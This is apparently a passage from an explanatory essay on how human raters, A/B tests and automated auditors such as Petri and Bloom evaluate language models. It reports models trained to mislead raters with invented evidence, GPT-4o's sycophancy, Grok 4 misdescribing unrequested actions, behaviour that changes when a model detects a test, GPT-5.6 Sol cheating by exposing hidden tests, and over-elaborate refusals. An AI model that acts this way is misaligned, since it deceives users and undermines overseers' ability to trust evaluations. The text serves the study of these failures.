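For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs and could run them on their own test cases. Raters had three minutes to judge each reading answer and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

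The answer keys make it possible to measure the raters' mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are correct, $T$ the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $F$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

$$\text{approval} = pT + (1-p)F$$

Without an answer key, developers see only the approval rate. If it rises from 50% to 60%, the model may be giving more correct answers, or its wrong answers may have become more convincing. Researchers who have a key can measure $p$, $T$ and $F$ separately. They use the benchmark to check the raters, whereas OpenAI's summarisation project used raters to check an automatic metric.

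### Approval rose and correctness didn't

Wen and colleagues trained models on three rewards. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple. The rule's results correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

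| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness hardly changed. In the first row, raters judging the trained model were less accurate than a coin toss. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error rate imply that the share of wrong answers raters accepted rose by about 22 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they accepted fell by about 10 points, so they had not simply become more lenient.

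The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 for each reward. With samples of that size, increases of 18 to 24 points are unlikely to be chance. The error rate rose for 71% of the raters in the first row, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few gullible raters can't explain the increases. The programming result is the least certain because it depends on only ten people. For reading questions, the raters used the full three minutes on both models' answers, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they did not become lazier.

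Wen and colleagues also trained models using the answer keys as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. The problem therefore seems to come from the gap between the reward and correctness, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might switch from defending one option to defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it made up statistics, and the rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, which can mislead even a rater who checks the quotation.

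The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the code relied on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but all of the rater's.

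This problem also affects informal evaluation. Developers can usually tell that a model has learned to exploit its reward by reading a few outputs, because the outputs look bad. Wen and colleagues point out that these spot checks may fail when a model has learned to convince its raters, since the same arguments can convince developers.

### Confident wording

Raters can miss errors even when the model hasn't been trained to convince them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed five language models to answer in different styles, including cautious and assertive ones. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

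| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the style where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style, so the styles may not differ in accuracy, but the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance. The researchers weren't neutral, since they knew what they were testing, but they probably also checked more thoroughly. The crowdworkers were supposed to look up facts, yet their rates of pay imply that they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of answers for seven kinds of error.

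In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score answers for overall quality and another mark their errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. More assertive answers also tended to get higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. A model trained on such scores could therefore learn to sound more certain without becoming more accurate. They also found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways too.

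### What raters believe about the agent

Raters' choices also depend on what they think an agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer road. The short road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a poor one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill may teach it to take a road it can't drive safely.

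They describe this with a version of the regret formula in which the agent's future play is what the rater expects from it, instead of perfect play. Suppose a safe move is worth 0, while a risky move leads to one more decision, worth 10 if the agent chooses correctly and −10 if it doesn't. If the rater thinks the agent will choose correctly with probability $q$, the risky move is worth

$$10q - 10(1-q) = 20q - 10$$

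A rater who thinks the agent will choose correctly 90% of the time ($q = 0.9$) values the risky move at 8 and prefers it. If the agent actually chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the move is worth −2.

To test whether beliefs matter in practice, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared pairs of clips, each pair showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crash were more likely to prefer the cautious drives ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. This is fairly weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent that looks more skilled than it is could lead raters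 to favour behaviour it can't carry out.

Accurate beliefs didn't always give the best results in simulations. In a grid world with cliffs, an agent that moved at random half the time did better with labels that allowed for those mistakes (an average return of −7.4) than with labels made assuming perfect play (−8.5). But when the agent moved at random only a tenth of the time, the labels made assuming perfect play worked better (3.1 compared with 1.5).

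### Objections to the reading experiment

Wen and colleagues gave raters only three minutes for the reading task, in which passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. At 250 words a minute, a rater could read only about a fifth of a passage in that time. Raters misjudged more than 40% of the answers even before the model's training. Wen and colleagues reply that much of the feedback companies collect comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend only a minute on it. This is a good defence of the experiment as a model of public votes, but a poor defence of it as a guide to how paid experts with plenty of time would perform. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different ability.

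Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the published code and found that the reading model had seen only the beginning of each passage during training. When they asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, it judged that about 88% did not. The reward model didn't see the passage at all. Since the reading model usually couldn't find the correct answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could reward little besides a convincing argument.

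Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training that used Arena votes, with three changes. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered.

| Version of the training | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | about 52% | about 50% |
| With the three changes | 49% | 72% |

When they kept the newer model and the new prompts but shortened the passages again, the model learned little beyond guessing. This suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the full passage.

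In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text. They add that shortening inputs is common in training software, and that they never rewarded or prompted the model to deceive people. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices and presents the training as standard practice.

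The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary preference training makes models misleading. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so they haven't overturned the finding that raters accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. Their improved model might still argue very convincingly for the 28% of answers it gets wrong. If raters accepted 70% of those, as they did in the original study, about 20% of all answers would be wrong but accepted, compared with 35% for the original trained model. A model can therefore become more persuasive when it is wrong and still mislead people less often.

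The programming result is less vulnerable to criticism. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that models have already misled users in products whose developers optimised for users' feedback.

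### Helping raters find the errors

More time and expertise probably help. Hosking and colleagues found far more factual errors than the crowdworkers did, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of expertise. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained annotators with an incentive to be accurate, or carefully combining several people's judgements. But Wen and colleagues' raters were trained and received bonuses for correct judgements, and they still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. Combining judgements won't help much if the same argument convinces every rater.

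Another approach is to have a language model help the rater, for example by criticising the answer or writing test cases. McAleese and colleagues reported in 2024 that critic models help catch bugs in other models' output. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that two-turn debates didn't help people with hard reading questions, but Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate did help. Khan and colleagues' judges also had a tool that checked whether quotations came from the text, which would expose invented quotations but not real ones taken out of context.

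Assistance can also mislead raters. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues (2023) in which people relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assistance doesn't test it on subtle, misleading errors, which matter most here.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs without raters, by training a small classifier on the model's internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. The classifier did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

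Developers can at least measure how often their raters make such mistakes by including tasks with known answers in the raters' ordinary work and counting how many wrong answers they accept. They would need to repeat the count with new answers from the model after each round of training, because training can raise the rate. In the programming task, raters accepted 30% of the untrained model's wrong answers and 48% of the trained model's.

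## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: testers' impressions against metrics

Wen and colleagues could count persuasive wrong answers because their tasks had answer keys, but there is no answer key for how a chatbot should respond to someone's business idea. OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Test scores and a trial with users favoured the update, but some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when this was inaccurate or against their interests.

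The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Fortune (2025) reports that users flooded social media with examples of the chatbot's overeager tone. One user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025). In a more worrying example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking so clearly.

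On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### A reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

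A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives 0.8 to a frank answer and 0.6 to a flattering one, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a weight of $w$ and the main reward has the rest, the frank answer leads by

$$(1-w)(0.8-0.6) + w(0.5-0.9) = 0.2 - 0.6w$$

Suppose two changes to the training each add 0.2 to $w$. With either change alone, the frank answer still leads by 0.08, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and an agent that maximises the reward will flatter. A team that tested the changes separately would not have seen the flattering answer take the lead.

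ChatGPT's users judge answers to their own requests, unlike InstructGPT's raters, who judged answers to other people's. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, who worked on the overoptimisation experiments with Gao, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that the agent overoptimised it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI did not publish the technical details.

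### What each check measured

OpenAI made many versions of the update and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, kept the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. It then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. The winner, which employees called HH, became the update.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
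| Offline evaluations on fixed prompts | generally good | none tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | good enough to proceed | they looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
| A/B test | users liked the update | flattery raises approval |
| Hands-on testing by experts | the model "felt" slightly off | testers noticed the tone, but the test had no explicit check for sycophancy |

Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements before the release, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI could have added one, since its published rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

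The A/B test recorded thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. The test probably measured what people liked accurately, but OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so the training and the test were both biased towards flattery. Casper and colleagues had warned about this kind of overlap.

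An average over users can also hide serious harm to a few of them. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of these users. Even if an update harmed all seven, their feedback would hardly change the average, and some of them might approve of the answers that harmed them.

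OpenAI promised in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if the company measured satisfaction by something other than how often people return, because HH had also done well on daily return.

The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG anyway because reverting to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If a company compares each update only with the one before, a gradual drift towards flattery can look like a series of improvements.

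### Whether people prefer flattery

Later experiments support the idea that sycophancy raises approval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. They chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but not significantly more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher on average, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations.

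In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared benchmark scores with users' ratings of the same chatbots. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no such instructions. They assigned 200 people to one version each to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Separately, they asked each version factual questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer.

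The objective version was right 81.9% of the time after this pressure, compared with 59.6% for the version without instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. But people were less satisfied with the objective version than with the one without instructions (3.76 against 4.41 on a five-point scale) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). A developer choosing between those two by user approval would have picked the version that gave in more easily.

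Extra flattery brought no significant further gain, perhaps because the version without instructions was already quite sycophantic. But with about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a quarter-point difference, which a company could detect by testing on thousands of users.

The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked the way the objective version expressed disagreement. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions of the chatbot. Flattery is probably more harmful when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication than when they are revising an email.

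### When a tester's doubt should stop a release

OpenAI's managers had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". They launched it, and later said that this was the wrong decision. OpenAI now promises to consider blocking a release because of the model's personality or other behaviour, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test results are good.

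The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI knew which behaviour to measure. However, some of the investigation's sources were anonymous, and once a warning has proved correct, people may remember it as clearer than it was.

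*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, proposes giving the testers a veto. If they collectively thought something was off, OpenAI would have to persuade them to approve the launch.

The value of a veto depends on how often testers worry without cause. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious problem, and that testers flag 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. They would flag 8 bad updates and 27 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of their warnings would be justified. A veto would still be worthwhile if a bad release did more than about 3.4 times as much damage as a needless delay (27 divided by 8). That may well be true for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but the veto would block about a third of all updates.

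Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers' worries about an update prove justified. The company published a detailed report on this release because it failed, and had no similar reason to write about an update that worried testers but caused no trouble. Lambert notes that odd models are common and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is either good or bad. Jessica adds that testers' judgements may be idiosyncratic, and doubts that they reveal much about how risky an update is.

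Running a targeted test whenever testers have doubts would avoid many of the needless delays. In the example, suppose the company tests all 35 flagged updates with a test that detects 90% of real problems and gives false alarms on 5% of good updates. The company would stop about seven of the eight bad updates and delay only one or two good ones. This works only if the testers can describe what worries them well enough for someone to design the test. If they can say only that the model seems "slightly off", rather than "too eager to agree", the company would first need to pay for more conversations with the model to find out what is wrong.

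### Sycophancy tests in later releases

System cards, the reports that developers publish about their tests of new models, now often include sycophancy. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported sycophancy scores on fixed prompts of 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model, where lower is better. OpenAI's A/B tests now measured sycophancy itself as well as people's reactions to it. In early tests on real conversations, it was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

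OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the evaluation may again miss the same problems that the training missed. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, another commentary, warns that training against obvious flattery could teach a model subtler forms, but still calls the change a large short-term improvement.

Some users disliked GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people who felt bereft when it replaced the older models, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report complaints that it was colder. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company therefore still had a commercial reason to favour what users like.

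Sycophancy takes several forms, and a low score on a test for one form doesn't rule out the others. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions agreed with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But when a user merely questioned its answers, even the strongly sycophantic version wrongly changed only 15% of them.

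Testers' impressions and metrics differed again in April 2026. According to *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a blog report on Anthropic's tests, expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". But its score on Anthropic's automated audit was very similar to earlier models' scores. The audit combines how often a behaviour occurs with how severe it is, so an average could hide a weakness that appears mainly when users argue back. Anthropic released the model, and readers could see both results.

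Developers can also overcorrect. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy than in the previous Sonnet model, but qualifies this by mentioning "wet blanket" responses.

Recent system cards describe some qualitative findings in more useful detail than "slightly off". Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* mentions a tendency towards over-elaborate refusals. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5's responses were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. A team can turn either observation into a test. OpenAI's cards rely more on fixed tests. The *GPT-5.5 system card* (2026) states that its results come from offline evaluations except where noted. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI also used difficult requests from real users and from people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

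Testers' impressions can also be used to justify releasing a model when formal tests are no longer informative. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review, argues that the model had outgrown Anthropic's formal tests and that the company proceeded "on the basis of vibes". A rule that lets testers' impressions block a release offers no protection when favourable impressions are the reason for the release.

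It is unclear whether OpenAI has held back any model since 2025 because of testers' impressions alone. System cards are a poor source on this because developers publish them for models they release. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had approved the April update and how OpenAI had verified its fixes, and noted that the company had not arranged independent verification. Outsiders would also need a record of the testers' doubts, including those that proved unfounded, to judge whether the new rule works.

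## Making informal testing repeatable: user tests, automated auditors and transcript review

OpenAI's expert testers felt that something was off about the GPT-4o update, but such an impression is hard for others to reproduce. Itzhak and colleagues studied what people do when they vibe-test a model, then built a program that does something similar.

### What vibe-testers do

In a survey of 51 volunteers recruited through social media sites such as X and Reddit, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents most often tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. Correctness was their most common criterion (92%), followed by clarity (59%) and fit with the way they work (41%).

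The sample was small, and 94% of the volunteers were AI experts or other technical people, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary users. A model's scores could also still be right even if the model feels different from what they suggest.

Itzhak and colleagues then collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. In one, from Tom's Guide, the tester wanted a concept explained to a non-technical reader in terms of cooking, and judged the answers partly by how familiar and accessible they felt. The tester had personalised both the prompt and the criteria. Someone who cared more about detail could choose differently between the same two answers.

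The researchers found this pattern throughout the collection, but the collection can't show how common it is, because they had searched for phrases like "feels" and "I prefer" and kept only reports with a concrete test and a subjective judgement. They also used vibe-testing to choose the two language models that helped them label the reports.

### Simulating a particular user

Their program works on short Python problems from two existing benchmarks.

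1. A language model turns a description of a user, such as "I'm a novice Python student", into a profile of how the user asks questions and what they value in an answer.
2. A language model rewrites each problem the way this user might put it, without changing the task.
3. Two models answer. If only one of their programs passes the benchmark's tests, it wins. Otherwise, model judges compare the answers from the user's point of view on qualities such as clarity, and weights in the profile decide the winner.

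The researchers invented four users and fixed the weights before the experiments. As a control, they also reworded the problems neutrally, for example by adding "Perform the following task:". The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model, on one of the benchmarks.

| User profile | Original prompts | Neutral rewording | Personalised prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
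| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Correctness can't have decided many of these contests. GPT-5.1 would have won automatically whenever it alone was right, so its 1% win rate for the intermediate learner means this almost never happened. Likewise, its 91% win rate for the advanced developer means GPT-OSS-20B alone was right on fewer than one problem in ten. The judges decided nearly all the remaining contests on the other qualities.

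On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers that went straight to the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length, which suits a beginner but annoys an expert. GPT-5.1 probably did better with beginners' prompts because they asked for an explanation. A beginner who chose a model from the first column would pick GPT-OSS-20B, but one who tells the model what they need might be better off with GPT-5.1. The effect varies between models. For the beginner, Qwen3-32B's win rate over the smaller model in its family was 54% with either kind of prompt.

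No beginner took part, which is the study's weak point. Six graduate students played the beginner or the advanced developer and checked the model judges on 32 comparisons. On the original prompts, they agreed with the judges 89% of the time, though the researchers had chosen shorter comparisons on which at least two judges agreed. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts, and agreement on those was low. Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Eight comparisons would have been too few even if agreement had been high, since two judges who agree only 70% of the time would agree on all eight about 6% of the time.

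The 77% is therefore good evidence that the prompt can change a model judge's verdict, but only weak evidence of what beginners like. Showing a few dozen actual beginners the same pairs of answers would be a fairly cheap way to find out which they prefer.

### Automated auditors

The vibe-testing program stops after one answer, but behaviour such as flattery or deception may appear only after several turns. An automated auditor is a language model that probes another model through a whole conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool that works this way.

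1. A researcher describes a situation in plain language. In one of these seed instructions, the auditor plays a hospital patient who believes that their doctor is poisoning them through a drip.
2. The auditor writes the user's messages and invents the surroundings, such as files and the output of software tools. It reacts to what the target model does, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach.
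3. A judge model picks out key passages from the transcript and then scores it on 36 qualities, including deception of the user.
4. Researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and revise the instructions.

In 2025, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the strongest results. The transcripts helped to explain Grok 4's high deception score, as it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned.

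Reading transcripts also led Anthropic's researchers to run a controlled experiment. They had noticed that models working inside a fictional company sometimes reported its wrongdoing to outsiders. They used one model's transcripts to identify four possible influences on this behaviour, then varied each one. Models made fewer reports when the company's leaders weren't involved or when the company had done nothing wrong, but some still tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. The researchers suspect that these models were partly playing a role in a story.

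The average scores are harder to interpret than the transcripts. Suppose a model deceives the user in all 11 of the scenarios that tempt it to and in none of the other 100. Its average deception score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.10. *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios. If none of them tempted the model to deceive, its average would fall to 0.06 even though its behaviour had not changed. Anthropic therefore advises readers to compare models with each other and ignore the absolute values.

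Anthropic's original report compares the model judges with one another but not with people. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 was more lenient than other judges towards OpenAI's models.

The best evidence on how closely the judge agrees with people comes from a sister tool. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 model judges. The correlation was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 0.86 is the highest of 11 results, and with 40 transcripts its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The people who did the scoring had also written the judge's instructions and corrected the mistakes they had seen these two models make, so outside readers might agree with the judge less often. Agreement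 was highest for transcripts that clearly showed a behaviour or clearly didn't.

Petri is used for exploration, while Bloom measures one chosen behaviour. It generates many scenarios for that behaviour and counts how often the score reaches 7 out of 10. To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues instructed models to behave in ten unusual ways and checked whether it could distinguish them from the same models without the instructions, which it did in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself just as much.

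A good judge can't make up for a poor auditor. One of the odd models was supposed to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. With most auditors, it scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model, but with GPT-5 as auditor it scored only 1 point higher. A developer who had used only GPT-5 could have concluded that the behaviour hardly existed.

An automated auditor makes it much easier to follow up a tester's hunch, but people still have to think of the situations to test. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, although they could produce variations on an existing one. A year later, staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

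Anthropic also had an interest in the results, since it was ranking its own models against its competitors'. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred Petri to an independent nonprofit in May 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute was already using Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

### When a model recognises the test

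Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because the model may then behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the tests, the measured rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-a)\,r$$

With $r$ at 10%, the measured rate is 8% if the model recognises a fifth of the tests and 4% if it recognises three-fifths. A new version that differed only in recognising this larger share of the tests would appear to misbehave half as often.

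Many details can reveal that a message comes from an automated auditor. In one of Petri's scenarios, the messages carried dates from 2024, which a model trained on later data could recognise as out of date. Anthropic also compared auditors' messages with those of human chatbot users and found that the auditors asked 5.8 times as many questions per message and used the word "curious" 233 times as often.

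For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios to make them more plausible and added a classifier that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. With that reduction, a model that had mentioned being tested in 30 of 100 conversations would do so in about 16. Anthropic could count only suspicion that models stated, so the effect on unstated suspicion is unknown. Gemini 3 Pro stated suspicion more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but much less often than recent Claude models.

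Making the tests more realistic also made the results harder to interpret. To make the temptations less obvious, the researchers placed them later in the conversation, among ordinary material. Some models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because they had missed the opportunity. On a chart, this looks the same as better behaviour, and the researchers found the likely cause only by reading transcripts. Some clues that a scenario is a test can't be removed, because testing whether a model abuses unusual authority requires giving it that authority.

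A later version of Petri has an add-on that runs tests with the model's real system prompt and the software that surrounds it in actual use. In a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised its win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models gamed their tasks didn't change significantly. Perhaps awareness of being tested has little effect on whether models game their tasks, or perhaps the models could still tell that most of the audits were tests.

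A fixed test uses the same questions for every model, so researchers can change one clue, rerun the test and measure the effect. But published questions can end up in training data, and a model may then recognise them. An automated auditor writes new conversations that no model can have memorised, and it can rewind after an implausible message. However, it has to invent the whole setting as it goes, and a single mistake can reveal to the model that it is being tested. Two models may also see different mistakes, which makes them harder to compare.

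### Three scores from the same runs

Petri's judge sorts transcripts so that people can decide which to read. Transcript review can also change a benchmark score, because a program that checks only the final result doesn't check how the agent reached it. Reviewing transcripts serves the same purpose as the recordings that revealed the endless rallies in Pong.

METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long people need to complete software tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it submitted trial solutions containing hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

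The effect on the score was enormous because the time horizon comes from a curve. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes people $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that $b$ is 1 and that a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on five and fails one. The formula then gives a horizon of 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. METR's real calculation uses tasks of many lengths, but its results for GPT-5.6 Sol show a similar pattern.

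| Cheating runs | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 64 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 144 hours | over 270 hours | – |

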